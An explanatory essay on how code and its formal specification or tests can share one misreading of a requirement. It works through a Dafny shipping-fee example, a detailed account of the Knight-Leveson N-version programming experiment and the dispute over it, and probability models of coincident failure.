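# Shared misunderstandings in specifications and code

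## What it means for a specification to check code

A specification is a precise statement of what a program should do. Programmers write code to meet the specification, and then they or their tools check the code against it. When the check succeeds, people usually conclude that the program is right, which assumes that the specification describes what the people who asked for the program wanted. If the code and the specification rest on the same misunderstanding of the request, the code will match the specification but the program will still be wrong.

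The problem is older than language models, but it matters more in practice now that one model may write the code, the specification and the proof for a single task. A machine-checked proof is about the strongest evidence anyone can have about a program, so we should be exact about what it proves.

### From intent to proof

Intent is what people want a program to do. A requirement states that intent in ordinary language, for example in an email, and can be incomplete or ambiguous. A specification states the required behaviour more precisely, and a formal specification does so in a language that lets a machine check code against it. The implementation is the code.

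Turning a requirement into a specification takes facts about the software's environment as well as clearer wording. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, but the control software receives no signal when a person enters. It receives a signal when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. The developer therefore has to turn a requirement about visitors into a rule about coins, pushes and locks, using facts about the turnstile, such as that nobody can enter without first pushing the barrier. If one of those supposed facts is false, the software can meet the specification while visitors enter without paying.

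A formal specification of a single function is often a contract, which requires the result to meet a postcondition whenever the input meets a precondition. Verification means showing that the implementation satisfies its specification, here usually with a machine-checked proof. The proof covers every input that meets the precondition, whereas a test gives the expected output for one input, so a test suite covers only finitely many. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) places tests and contracts on one scale, as partial and fuller specifications of the same program.

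Checking code depends on an oracle, which decides whether a program's output on a given input is correct. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues also define a "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. Outside trivial cases nobody has one, so people use documents or tools as oracles instead. When none of these will do, the last resort is a person who knows what the program is for.

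A person or a model can carry out each step between these artifacts. The sequence in *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) is to write a formal specification from the requirement, then code that satisfies the specification, then a proof that the code does so. If the specification is right, a theorem prover can grade the code and the proof mechanically. The comparable check for the specification is type checking, which catches malformed specifications but not well-formed ones that state the wrong requirement. The order can vary, since people write tests after the code and sometimes extract a specification from existing code.

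### An example: free shipping

Suppose a shop owner asks for a function that sets the shipping fee, and gives the requirement as "orders over $50 ship free". She means the total after discounts. The programmer takes it to mean the total before discounts, and so does whoever writes the postcondition. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the result could look like this, with amounts in whole dollars and a standard fee of $6:

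```
method ShippingFee(subtotal: int, discount: int) returns (fee: int)
  requires 0 <= discount <= subtotal
  ensures fee == 0 <==> subtotal > 50
{
  if subtotal > 50 { fee := 0; } else { fee := 6; }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, and the `ensures` line is the postcondition. The postcondition is that the fee is zero exactly when the subtotal is over 50. The verifier proves this by checking the two branches of the code. If the subtotal is over 50, the code sets the fee to 0, so both sides of the equivalence are true. Otherwise the fee is 6, and both sides are false. The equivalence therefore holds for every subtotal and every discount. The proof is valid, but it doesn't use the owner's sentence, because the verifier's only inputs are the code and the contract.

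Now replace the postcondition with one from the right reading:

```
  ensures fee == 0 <==> subtotal - discount > 50
```

The second branch still verifies, since a subtotal of at most 50 stays at most 50 after a discount. In the first branch the fee is 0, so the verifier has to derive `subtotal - discount > 50` from `subtotal > 50` and the precondition, but it does not follow from them. A $60 order with a $15 discount is a counterexample, because the customer pays $45 for the goods and the code ships them free. The code fails on exactly the orders whose subtotal is over $50 but whose discounted total is not.

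The failed proof shows that the code and the postcondition disagree, but not which one is wrong. If the owner had meant the total before discounts, the same failure would have revealed an error in the specification.

The same is true of tests, on a smaller scale. An order of $60 or $40 without a discount has the same fee under either reading, so a test on it passes whatever the owner meant. The fee for the $60 order with the $15 discount depends on the reading, so a test on that order could reveal the misunderstanding. But a tester who shares the programmer's reading will expect a fee of 0, and that test will pass too.

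A specification can also let the faulty code through without any misreading, by asking for too little. Taken literally, "orders over $50 ship free" promises something about large orders and nothing about small ones:

```
  ensures subtotal - discount > 50 ==> fee == 0
```

This uses the right total, but the faulty code still satisfies it, because any order over $50 after discounts was also over $50 before them. A function that never charges for shipping satisfies it too. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a sorting function whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, so a program that always returns an empty list meets it. In the most extreme case, the specification has no general postcondition. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) gives an example from a Dafny pipeline, where the expected results were written into the program as statements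 that Dafny assumes during the proof and checks only at run time. The verifier's acceptance therefore established properties such as termination, but nothing general about the results.

Barr and colleagues have words for the difference. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right according to the ground truth, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. Leaving aside the size of the fee, which none of these postconditions pins down, the one-way postcondition is complete but unsound. The before-discount postcondition is neither, since on the $60 order it accepts free shipping and rejects the $6 fee that the owner wants. (Lahiri uses "sound" and "complete" the other way round when he applies them to specifications, which is worth knowing before comparing figures across this literature.)

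Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, distinguish three sets of behaviours: those the requirement allows, those the implementation has, and those the specification allows. A faithful specification allows the same behaviours as the requirement. Verification compares the implementation only with the specification, so when the code is wrong, a faithful specification should make verification fail, and a pass suggests that the specification is unfaithful. Wang and colleagues treat the requirement as the standard of correctness, which is reasonable for the programming-contest problems they study. The shop owner's sentence is a harder case because it does not determine one set of behaviours. The standard that matters there is a fourth set, the behaviours she has in mind.

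### Where a shared error comes from

A shared misreading is one wrong understanding of the requirement that appears in both the code and the specification or tests, producing a false agreement between them. *Dependability Modeling and Evaluation of Software Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Kanoun and Laprie, 1990) traces "related faults" either to the common specification or to dependencies between the separate designs and implementations. Here it helps to split the dependencies in two, which gives three sources: a faulty requirement, the same mistake made twice, and copying.

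A faulty requirement either gets the point at issue wrong or omits it. The shipping sentence doesn't mention discounts. Lahiri gives a similar example, a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reader keeps a single copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Another drops every number that occurs more than once and returns 1, 3, 4. An omission does not guarantee a shared error, since two readers may fill the gap differently, and then the check fails and someone asks about it. If the text is plainly wrong (say the owner typed $50 instead of $80), careful readers will all reproduce the error, so adding more readers doesn't help and the correction has to come from outside the text.

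Two people can make the same mistake even when the text is clear. "Over $50" excludes an order of exactly $50, but a programmer in a hurry can still write "at least 50", and so can someone who writes the postcondition in a hurry and has never met the programmer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on a hard problem even when they work separately, and gave incorrect treatment of boundary conditions as an example. A second reader still helps here because he might read the sentence correctly, but how much he helps depends on how often two readers make the same mistake.

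When a specification or test is copied from the code, the intent has been interpreted only once. For example, someone might write the postcondition by looking at the `if` line, or write the test by running the program and recording its output. Wang and colleagues call a specification "misled" when it passes verification by following an incorrect implementation. The agreement can look just like agreement between two careful people, but it provides no information about intent.

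In *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, Rovai (2026) describes a program he wrote to compare two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit and count the cases where they disagreed about whether an object was still there. As a safeguard, the program computed the count twice, once in Python from the source files and once by queries over a graph database. Both routes gave 932, but a later check against each object's recorded history gave 220. Although the routes used different languages and data structures, both imported the same list of status codes meaning "gone" and treated every code missing from it as "in orbit", including the codes for docking and explosion. Rovai then showed the faulty code to three language models and asked for a second computation of the count, in some trials an explicitly independent one and in others one that shared no code. Of 75 attempts, 72 returned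 932. Supplying the catalogue's own definitions of the codes didn't help, as 29 of the 30 attempts that had them also returned 932. These results cover one pipeline and one kind of defect, so they don't give a general rate, but they are a reason not to assume that asking for an independent check produces one.

It is rarely possible to tell from the finished code and specification which source produced a shared error. The faulty shipping function and its matching postcondition could have come from two people who filled a gap in the requirements in the same way, or from one person who wrote the code and then paraphrased it as the postcondition. Telling these cases apart requires knowing who wrote each part and what they were working from.

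### The specification as one more version

Engineers studied a similar problem decades before models generated code. In 1977 and 1978, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming as a software counterpart to running redundant copies of hardware. As Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) summarise the design in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, N teams separately implement the same document, all the versions run on each input, and a vote decides the output. In that literature, the shared document is called the specification. When it is written in ordinary prose, it has the same role as the requirement here.

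Advocates hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail independently, meaning that one version's failure on an input would not change the chance of another failing on it. The majority output would then very rarely be wrong. Knight and Leveson report that some advocates went further and proposed testing critical software by running two versions on large numbers of inputs and assuming the output was correct wherever the two agreed. People make the same inference when code passes its specification. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption on 27 programs and found that they failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

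These experiments are relevant to specifications because a person or a model also writes a specification after reading the requirement. The specification can be seen as another version of the program in a different language, with the verifier replacing the vote. Testing practice already treats specifications and programs as interchangeable to some extent. The literature review *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles* (2021) lists among the possible oracles a specification, the output of another program, a past version of the same program and a person's inspection.

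Arlat, Kanoun and Laprie built the idea into a model of a related design, the recovery block. In a recovery block, a primary program runs first, an acceptance test judges its result, and a secondary program takes over if the test rejects it. In their model, a fault common to the two programs leads to a detected failure, because the acceptance test rejects both results. A fault common to the primary program and the acceptance test leads to what they call a catastrophic failure, in which the wrong result is output undetected. A specification that shares a misreading with the code fails as a check in the same way.

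The comparison with a second program is imperfect, mainly because a specification can state what is wanted without saying how to compute it. A full specification of sorting requires an output in order that contains the same items as the input. It has no loop or index, so its author has no occasion to repeat the programmer's off-by-one error, as the author of a second sorting program might. A specification is therefore likely to share fewer errors of method with the code than a second program would. This doesn't make shared errors about what is wanted any less likely, and in the shipping example there is hardly any method to get wrong, because the postcondition and the `if` line are nearly the same text.

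Researchers have disagreed about how different a specification should be from the code. Hayes and Jones argued that making specifications executable can restrict what they express and adversely affect implementations. In reply, *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable* (Fuchs, 1992) argued for specifications that users can run, so that they get immediate feedback on what the future software will do. An executable specification is a version in the full sense. It is closer to the code than a specification that can't be run, but the shop owner could try it out on a $60 order.

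Two more differences affect how far results carry over. A version must produce an output for every input, but a specification may leave cases open, as the one-way postcondition did, and so can miss an error that it does not share. Comparing two programs by running them also covers only the inputs someone ran, while a proof covers all inputs. A proof against the right postcondition would have found the discounted $60 order even if nobody had thought to test it.

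## The Knight-Leveson experiment: 27 programs from one specification

To find out how often people independently make the same mistake, an experimenter has to give them a sound specification and stop them from copying each other. Knight and Leveson tried to do both with 27 student programmers at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, and published the full results in January 1986.

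Earlier experiments with N-version programming had not settled whether versions fail independently. In two of them, the researchers assumed an output was correct if both versions produced it, so they could not have noticed an error that the versions shared. Other experiments found common faults but were not designed to test for independence. Knight and Leveson needed more versions and a way to check outputs that didn't rely on the versions agreeing.

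### The task and the rules

The students wrote part of an imaginary anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 points in a plane, which represent radar echoes, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. It first evaluates fifteen "launch interceptor conditions", each a true-or-false question about the points, such as whether a set of them fits inside a circle of a given radius. The program then combines the conditions in pairs. A table in the input gives the rule for each pair: both conditions must hold, one is enough, or the pair doesn't count. The result is a 15-by-15 table of true and false values, which the program reduces to a list of fifteen values and then to one launch decision, true only if all fifteen are true. That makes 225 + 15 + 1 = 241 results for each input. A version failed on an input if any of the 241 was wrong or if it raised an error while running.

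The problem came from an aerospace company, and the Research Triangle Institute had already used it in a study with three versions of the program. The specification turned out to be ambiguous in that study, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it before giving it to their students. The rewritten specification is mostly ordinary prose, so it has the same role as the shop owner's sentence about free shipping, though it is far more precise.

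Nine of the programmers were at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine, all in graduate or final-year classes. Each wrote one program in Pascal, using any method they liked. The instructions forbade them to discuss the project with each other, but they could consult textbooks and mathematicians, since two companies working separately might use the same references. The programmers emailed their questions about the specification, and if a question revealed a general flaw in it, everyone received the answer. Their work logs show that they spent on average about 5 hours reading the specification, 16 designing and writing the program, and 27 testing and debugging it.

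Each student had 15 sample inputs with the expected outputs. The finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Each program got a different set of 200, because a common set could have removed a shared fault from every version. A test of this size catches programs that fail often, but it usually misses a program that fails on 7 inputs in 10,000, which turned out to be the average rate. Such a program has about an 87% chance of passing.

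Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs, using fifteen computers at various times between May and September 1984. They compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, the "gold" program from the earlier study. It had already run on several million test cases, and people at Virginia had translated it into Pascal and then reviewed its code.

The gold program served as the oracle, but it could itself have been wrong. Knight and Leveson point out that an error common to all 27 versions and the gold program would have gone unnoticed, and would only have strengthened their conclusion. An error that the gold program shared with only some versions would be a bigger problem, because the versions with the right answer would be counted as failing together. However, at most eight versions disagreed with the gold program on any one input, so at least 19 separately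 written versions would have had to share such an error. That makes it an unlikely explanation for the results.

### How often the versions failed together

Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed in a million inputs, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of them. The worst succeeded on 99%. Most were more reliable than their programmers had estimated.

But 1,255 inputs defeated two or more versions:

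| Versions that failed on the input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Some coincident failures would occur even if the versions failed independently, so the next step is to work out how many. Let p1 be the failure rate of the first version, p2 that of the second, and so on. Knight and Leveson took each version's rate to be the same for every random input. Under independence, the probabilities that no version fails on an input, that exactly one fails, and that more than one fails are:

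```
P0    = (1 - p1)(1 - p2) ... (1 - p27)
P1    = P0·p1/(1 - p1) + P0·p2/(1 - p2) + ... + P0·p27/(1 - p27)
Pmore = 1 - P0 - P1
```

Each term of P1 is the product for "no version fails" with one version's chance of success replaced by its chance of failure. With the published failure counts, P0 is 0.981165 and P1 is 0.018708. That leaves 0.000127 for Pmore, or about 127 inputs in a million. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives the same figure. The test statistic in the 1986 paper corresponds to about 126, a negligible difference. The observed number was about ten times as large.

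The test statistic measures how surprising that gap would be if the versions failed independently. In that case, the number of inputs on which several versions fail would vary by chance from one set of a million inputs to another, with a standard deviation of √(n × Pmore × (1 − Pmore)), or about 11, where n is the number of inputs. The observed count exceeds the expected one by about 1,128, which is roughly 100 standard deviations. Knight and Leveson give the exact value as 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have let them reject independence at the 99% confidence level. Their calculation approximates the count with a normal distribution. Shape of Code notes that such approximations have problems when probabilities are close to zero, but that this makes no difference with a gap this large.

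The statistic of 100 would have grown with more tests even if the programs had stayed the same, so its size doesn't directly measure how strong the dependence was. The counts of joint failures are a better guide to strength, especially for larger groups of versions. If the versions had failed independently, three or more would have failed together on about one input in two million. In the experiment, this happened on 704 inputs in one million.

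The dependence also varied widely between pairs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. Independence would predict 0.3 joint failures for that pair. Versions 6 and 22 failed together on 15 inputs, not far from the 11 that independence predicts. Six Virginia versions and fifteen Irvine versions failed at least once. Of the 90 cross-university pairs they form, 54 never failed on the same input.

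These counts give a rough estimate of how well comparing two of the programs would have exposed failures. For a randomly chosen failure, the chance that another randomly chosen version failed on the same input was about 1.8%, compared with 0.05% if the versions had failed independently. Comparison with a second program would therefore have exposed at least 98% of the failures, which is a lot for a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. But this figure is an average over all pairs, and comparing version 8 with version 20 might have exposed none of version 8's 323 failures.

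"Might" is necessary because two versions can fail on the same input but get different results wrong among the 241, and comparing their outputs would then reveal an error. If both get the same result wrong, they must agree, because each result is either true or false.

### Two mistakes that several programmers made

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, counting each version's faults separately, and about half involved two or more versions. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, counts eight different faults that recurred in similar form, none in more than four versions. Most of the shared faults were harder to see than ordinary slips, such as a function call in which a programmer typed `y[i]` instead of `y[j]`, causing 1,297 failures.

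One of them involved comparing angles, which the specification requires the program to compute. Because computers store real numbers with limited precision, all the programmers had to use a supplied comparison function that ignores very small differences. Four programmers compared the cosines of the angles instead of the angles themselves. This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because between 0 and 180 degrees a larger angle always has a smaller cosine. But the cosine hardly changes near 0 and 180 degrees, so two angles that differ noticeably can have nearly equal cosines.

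Suppose the comparison function treats numbers less than a millionth apart as equal. Angles of 0 and 0.001 radians (about 0.06 degrees) differ by a thousandth, so the function treats them as different. Their cosines, 1 and 0.9999995, differ by half a millionth, so it treats the cosines as equal. In borderline cases like this one, the four versions disagreed with the gold program. Although they shared this fault, they seldom failed together. It caused between 71 and 206 failures in each version, but made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times.

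The other fault was in determining whether three points are in line, which the specification requires the program to do. One way is to use one of the points as a vertex and measure the angle between the directions to the other two. For the points (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0), the angle at (0,0) is zero because the other two points are in the same direction, and the angle at (1,0) is 180 degrees because they are in opposite directions. Either angle means that the points are in line, but more than one programmer tested for zero and forgot about 180. Such a program recognises the line or misses it depending on which point it uses as the vertex.

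This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed on all 37 inputs where the second failed. Knight and Leveson attribute the different counts to how the fault interacted with the rest of each program.

The straight-line mistake could easily carry over to a formal specification. Someone defining "on a straight line" for a verifier may also think of the angle and forget 180 degrees. If they use the same vertex as the programmer, the verifier will accept the faulty test. The cosine mistake is less likely to carry over, because it is an error of method.

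Programs could also fail together without sharing a mistake. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures back to the code. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, but other versions tended to fail on the same inputs even though their errors looked different. They concluded that certain special cases cause difficulty in several parts of a solution, and proposed a formal model to explain this effect.

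### Whether the specification was to blame

Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused the common faults, writing that "none involve ambiguity, inconsistency, or deficiency in the specification". They had rewritten the specification after the earlier study, and they thought the faults were too subtle to have come from it. They attributed the cosine fault to a lack of understanding of numerical analysis and the straight-line fault to a lack of understanding of geometry.

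This was their opinion of a document they had prepared themselves, based on what they called a preliminary analysis. Bishop says only that they "claimed" the specification had no effect on the outcome. Still, the two faults they describe support their claim. "On a straight line" has one meaning, and a programmer who forgets the 180-degree case would presumably agree, if shown the three points, that they were in line. Both faults are mistakes about what a sentence implies for a program, rather than misreadings of the sentence in the narrow sense.

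Copying is an unlikely explanation too. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved versions from both universities, whose students were some 3,000 miles apart and didn't know each other. The students could have used the same textbooks, which Knight and Leveson deliberately allowed, and all had taken university courses in mathematics and computer science. The main remaining possibility is that people with similar training find the same things difficult and get them wrong in the same way, even when they work alone from a sound specification.

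Later papers sometimes blame ambiguity in the specification. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, write that the experiment showed versions failing together because of "shared interpretations of ambiguous specifications", among other causes. The background section of *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, which repeats the experiment with language models, also attributes coincident failures in general largely to ambiguous specifications. (It gives the number of versions that failed at least once as 24, but the 1986 figures show 21.) Other experiments did find that the specification was the main source of common faults, but that explanation is wrong for this one. If ambiguity had caused the shared faults, a clearer specification would have been the remedy, but the programmers already had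 one that its writers considered clear, and they still made the same mistakes.

### The dispute with supporters of N-version programming

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph objected to the experiment. Around 1990, Knight and Leveson quoted these objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Both sides wrote angrily, but much of their disagreement was about substance.

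Part of the disagreement arose because the two sides were defending different things. Avizienis had conjectured that separate development would make similar errors in two versions unlikely, without saying how unlikely. Knight and Leveson replied that nobody can test a claim with no number in it, so they had tested statistical independence, which has an exact definition and which some practitioners assumed. Both sides could be right. In the experiment, two or more versions failed together on about one input in 800, which someone might reasonably call rare. But that was ten times the rate that independence predicts, so anyone who assumes independence when calculating a voting system's reliability will get a figure that is much too high.

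**Student programmers.** Joseph called the experiment a classroom assignment, and Avizienis referred to "classroom programmers". Of the 27 programmers, 21 had less than a year of programming experience outside their degree courses. But the critics' own experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) also relied on students. Avizienis pointed out that in the latest of these, the students worked in pairs, for pay, during twelve weeks of summer without classes. Knight and Leveson could not see why this should make people less likely to make similar errors. They also reported that one Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional scientific programming experience, and that his program's failures correlated with those of a Virginia student who had no professional experience.

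One case can't show that professionals would have done no better. Shape of Code notes that later studies with human programmers found much lower error rates, and suggests that using students raised the rate in 1986. That seems plausible, but it concerns how often the programs failed, and the dispute was over whether they failed together more often than their individual failure rates would predict. Knight and Leveson suggest that students' errors might be more random than professionals', which would make coincident failures less common among students, but they had no data on this either.

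Avizienis argued that the experiment had measured a casual way of writing several programs, and that his group's method would have eliminated most of the faults before acceptance. *Dependable Computing Depends on Structured Fault Tolerance* (1995) describes this method, which adds rules for N-version work to a conventional development process. Some rules isolate the teams to close what he calls "fault leak" links, such as casual conversations, shared flaws in training or manuals, and a common faulty compiler. Others encourage the teams to produce different designs and help the running system detect errors.

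Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the published definition of N-version programming, and that their rules for communication and isolation were the same as those of the UCLA experiment. They also argued that the UCLA method left the programmers less room to differ. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long, compared with six for the launch interceptor, and prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures as well as the required behaviour. The UCLA researchers found few identical faults when they compared their programs with each other, but Knight and Leveson said that the designs were practically identical and that the comparison therefore had little chance of finding any.

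The critics also said their own results differed. According to Knight and Leveson, the published reports on the latest UCLA experiment gave fault counts but no failure rates, and no evidence that the programs had been tested for independence. The failure rates published for earlier UCLA experiments were much higher than Knight and Leveson's, although one of those experiments may have used deliberately difficult inputs. The closest to a fair comparison was a NASA-led experiment with 20 versions from four universities and a development method similar to UCLA's. The group that analysed it, which included Kelly, one of the critics, also found that the failures were not independent.

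The critics had a better case on the number of shared faults. According to Bishop, the launch interceptor programs had about three faults per thousand lines of code. In a later experiment with the more disciplined method, the figure was about 0.5 after one acceptance test and 0.05 after a second. The 12 versions in that experiment had only two similar faults, compared with eight in the 27 launch interceptor programs. More extensive acceptance testing explains part of the difference, so we can't tell from these figures how much effect the rules for separate teams had. The figures do suggest that careful development leaves fewer faults of every kind, including shared ones. Isolation by itself is a weaker remedy, because it stops programmers from passing errors to each other but doesn't stop them from making the same error independently. Brilliant and colleagues likewise expected little benefit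 from minor changes in the development environment.

Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests far too few, and completely unacceptable for life-critical systems. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedure was not sufficient for such systems, and said they had never claimed it was. The programmers had already tested their own work, and the 200 inputs were used only to confirm that each program was fit for the experiment. Knight and Leveson also wrote in their 1986 paper that each random input represented an unusual event on the radar. If such an event occurred every ten minutes, a million of them would take about twenty years, and 200 would be a realistic number for a manufacturer to test.

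More tests would have removed some faults, but which ones depends on how much of the input space each fault affects. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) maps the inputs on which each of two faults causes failures, varying two coordinates and holding everything else fixed. The faulty program failed at every point inside the mapped regions. The coordinates range from −40 to 40. For one fault, a grid with steps of 0.2 was fine enough to show the region, but the other needed steps of a millionth. Random tests will soon find a region of the first size but could miss one of the second size almost indefinitely.

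Kelly's version of the objection was that programs without systematic testing contain related faults. Knight and Leveson answered that every N-version experiment they knew of had found related faults, however the programs were tested. They cited a study by Shimeall and Leveson with eight versions, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. They suggested that the people who write the tests may make the same mistakes as the programmers. In the UCLA experiment, researchers found one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance and another among the 11 found afterwards. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that testing removes individual slips more readily than shared mistakes.

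Critics also objected to how the experiment counted failures. Avizienis and Lyu incorrectly said that it had reduced 241 conditions to one launch decision. Joseph argued that a voting system produces a wrong result only if the failing versions make similar errors, so the system should not be counted as failing when a majority of versions make different errors. Knight and Leveson answered that a system has also failed if it can't produce a result when one is required. When they repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 elements, as a critic had suggested, the results didn't change.

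Bishop later made a technical point that deserves more weight than most of these objections. He notes that the launch interceptor specification contains many "or" operations, which can hide an internal error on most inputs and expose it on the same few inputs in every version. He estimates that this alone could raise the rate of coincident failure ten- or a hundredfold, and suggests that the problem may be close to a worst case. The tenfold excess therefore does not measure how often people make the same mistake, and the evidence for shared mistakes comes from the faults themselves.

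### What Knight and Leveson concluded

Knight and Leveson concluded only that the assumption of independent errors does not hold for this particular problem. They didn't know whether the result would extend to other programs, and called for more experiments. They also limited the result to small pieces of larger systems, since the programs had only 327 to 1,004 lines.

Knight and Leveson also did not conclude that N-version programming doesn't work. In the reply they give an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single versions and 0.00004 for groups of three. The 1986 paper's failure counts for each version, together with the table above, give more detailed figures. A single version failed on an average of 702 inputs in a million, while a majority failed on about 37 in an average group of three. Voting therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 19, but if the versions had failed independently,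 a majority would have failed on only about one input in a million.

How much that shortfall matters depends on how the result will be used. Knight and Leveson suggested that a system with more versions might still reach the required reliability if its designers used a model that allowed for coincident errors. For critical systems whose safety case assumed independence, they recommended waiting for further evidence. According to the reply, a critical system in commercial aviation may in practice fail no more than once in a billion hours of operation, and nobody had shown that N-version programming could guarantee anything close to that.

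## Why separately written work fails on the same inputs

A year before Knight and Leveson published their full results, Eckhardt and Lee published an explanation for these joint failures in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They found that even when programmers have no influence on each other, their programs will still tend to fail together more often than independence predicts, unless every input is equally hard to get right. The argument takes a few lines of probability, and it also applies to a specification and the code it checks.

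### Some inputs are harder than others

Of all the programmers who might write a particular program, some proportion θ(x) would produce a version that fails on a given input x. Eckhardt and Lee called θ(x) the intensity of coincident errors, and later writers call it the difficulty of the input. The difficulty is 0 if every version handles the input correctly and 0.1 if a tenth of the versions fail on it.

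Pick a programmer at random, and pick an input at random according to how often each input occurs in use. The chance of a failure is the average difficulty, E[θ]. Now pick a second programmer who has never met the first. On a particular input x, both programs fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), because the two people work separately. On a random input, the probability is the average of that square:

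```
P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)
```

The difficulty of an input, θ, is the probability that a separately written program fails on it. If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be the product of their failure rates, (E[θ])². The actual probability is higher by the variance of θ, which is zero only if practically all inputs are equally difficult.

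Suppose that 1% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.1 and the rest have a difficulty of 0:

```
E[θ]    = 0.01 × 0.1    = 0.001       one failure in a thousand
(E[θ])² = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001    one joint failure in a million
E[θ²]   = 0.01 × 0.1²   = 0.0001      one joint failure in ten thousand
```

The programs fail together a hundred times as often as independence predicts, although neither programmer influenced the other. This happens because a failure is evidence about the input. Before we see any results, the second program has a one in a thousand chance of failing. Once the first program has failed, we know that the input is one of the hard ones, on which the second program fails one time in ten. (In the launch interceptor experiment, the corresponding chance was about 1.8%, against an average failure rate of 0.07%.)

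Low failure rates don't make failures independent. If every input had a difficulty of 0.001, the average would be the same as in the example, but the programs would fail together only once in a million inputs. Eckhardt and Lee pointed out that anyone who uses the independence formula implicitly assumes constant difficulty, which they thought was unlikely in most applications.

The difficulty of an input depends on which programs people tend to write. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with four possible programs and five inputs. Two of the programs fail on exactly the same inputs, and a team has a 60% chance of writing one of those two. A single program fails on 0.58% of inputs in use. Two separately written programs fail together on 0.37%, compared with 0.003% if their failures were independent. A different development process would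 change the chance of each program being written, and therefore the difficulty of each input.

These figures are averages over all possible pairs. A particular pair can do much better, as many pairs in the launch interceptor experiment did, or much worse. Nobody can work out θ(x) for a new program, because that would take many separately written versions. The model therefore gives a reason to expect dependence but no estimate of it for a particular pair. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that developers can't claim one joint failure in a million inputs on the grounds that each version fails once in a thousand, and that they have to measure the pair.

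### Where the difficulty comes from

The difficulty θ can vary for reasons other than how hard the problem is. One is the "or" logic that Bishop identified in the launch interceptor specification, where a condition that is wrongly true changes the output only if the correct output is false. Bishop shows that the programs then fail together about 1/P0 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, where P0 is the proportion of inputs on which the correct output is false. If P0 is 1%, the factor is about 100. This is the same calculation as in the example above, with every failure confined to the same 1% of inputs, and the programs can fail together this often without any shared misunderstanding.

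A faulty requirement, a repeated mistake and copying affect the calculation in different ways. If the shop owner typed $50 instead of $80, a $60 order has a difficulty of 1. Since 1 squared is still 1, both versions fail on such orders as often as either one does. An ordinary slip, such as giving free shipping to an order of exactly $50, might have a difficulty of 0.05, so a second programmer would avoid it 19 times out of 20.

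The formula multiplies θ(x) by θ(x) because it assumes that two people are picked at random and work separately. That assumption fails when someone writes a postcondition by paraphrasing the code. If the copy reproduces every error in the code, the chance that both are wrong is E[θ]. In the example, that means one joint failure in a thousand inputs, ten times the rate for two people who worked separately.

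Adding versions and taking a majority vote helps as long as most programmers get each input right, but it helps less than it would if the versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population in which all programmers handle the same 99% or so of inputs correctly, and no more than a tenth fail on any other input. Bringing the chance of a wrong majority below one in a billion would take five versions if failures were independent, but it took seventeen in their model.

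When most programmers would get an input wrong, adding more versions makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong. Suppose a specification says "orders over $50" and means the total after discounts, but 60% of programmers take it to mean the total before discounts. One program then has a 60% chance of being wrong about a $60 order with a $15 discount. A majority vote of three programs has a 65% chance of being wrong, and a vote of eleven has a 75% chance.

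### When two methods find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee took both programmers from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions written by different methods, for example in different languages or with different testing rules. Each method has its own difficulties, θA(x) and θB(x), so the probability of a joint failure becomes:

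```
P(both fail) = E[θA·θB] = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)
```

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, and then the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

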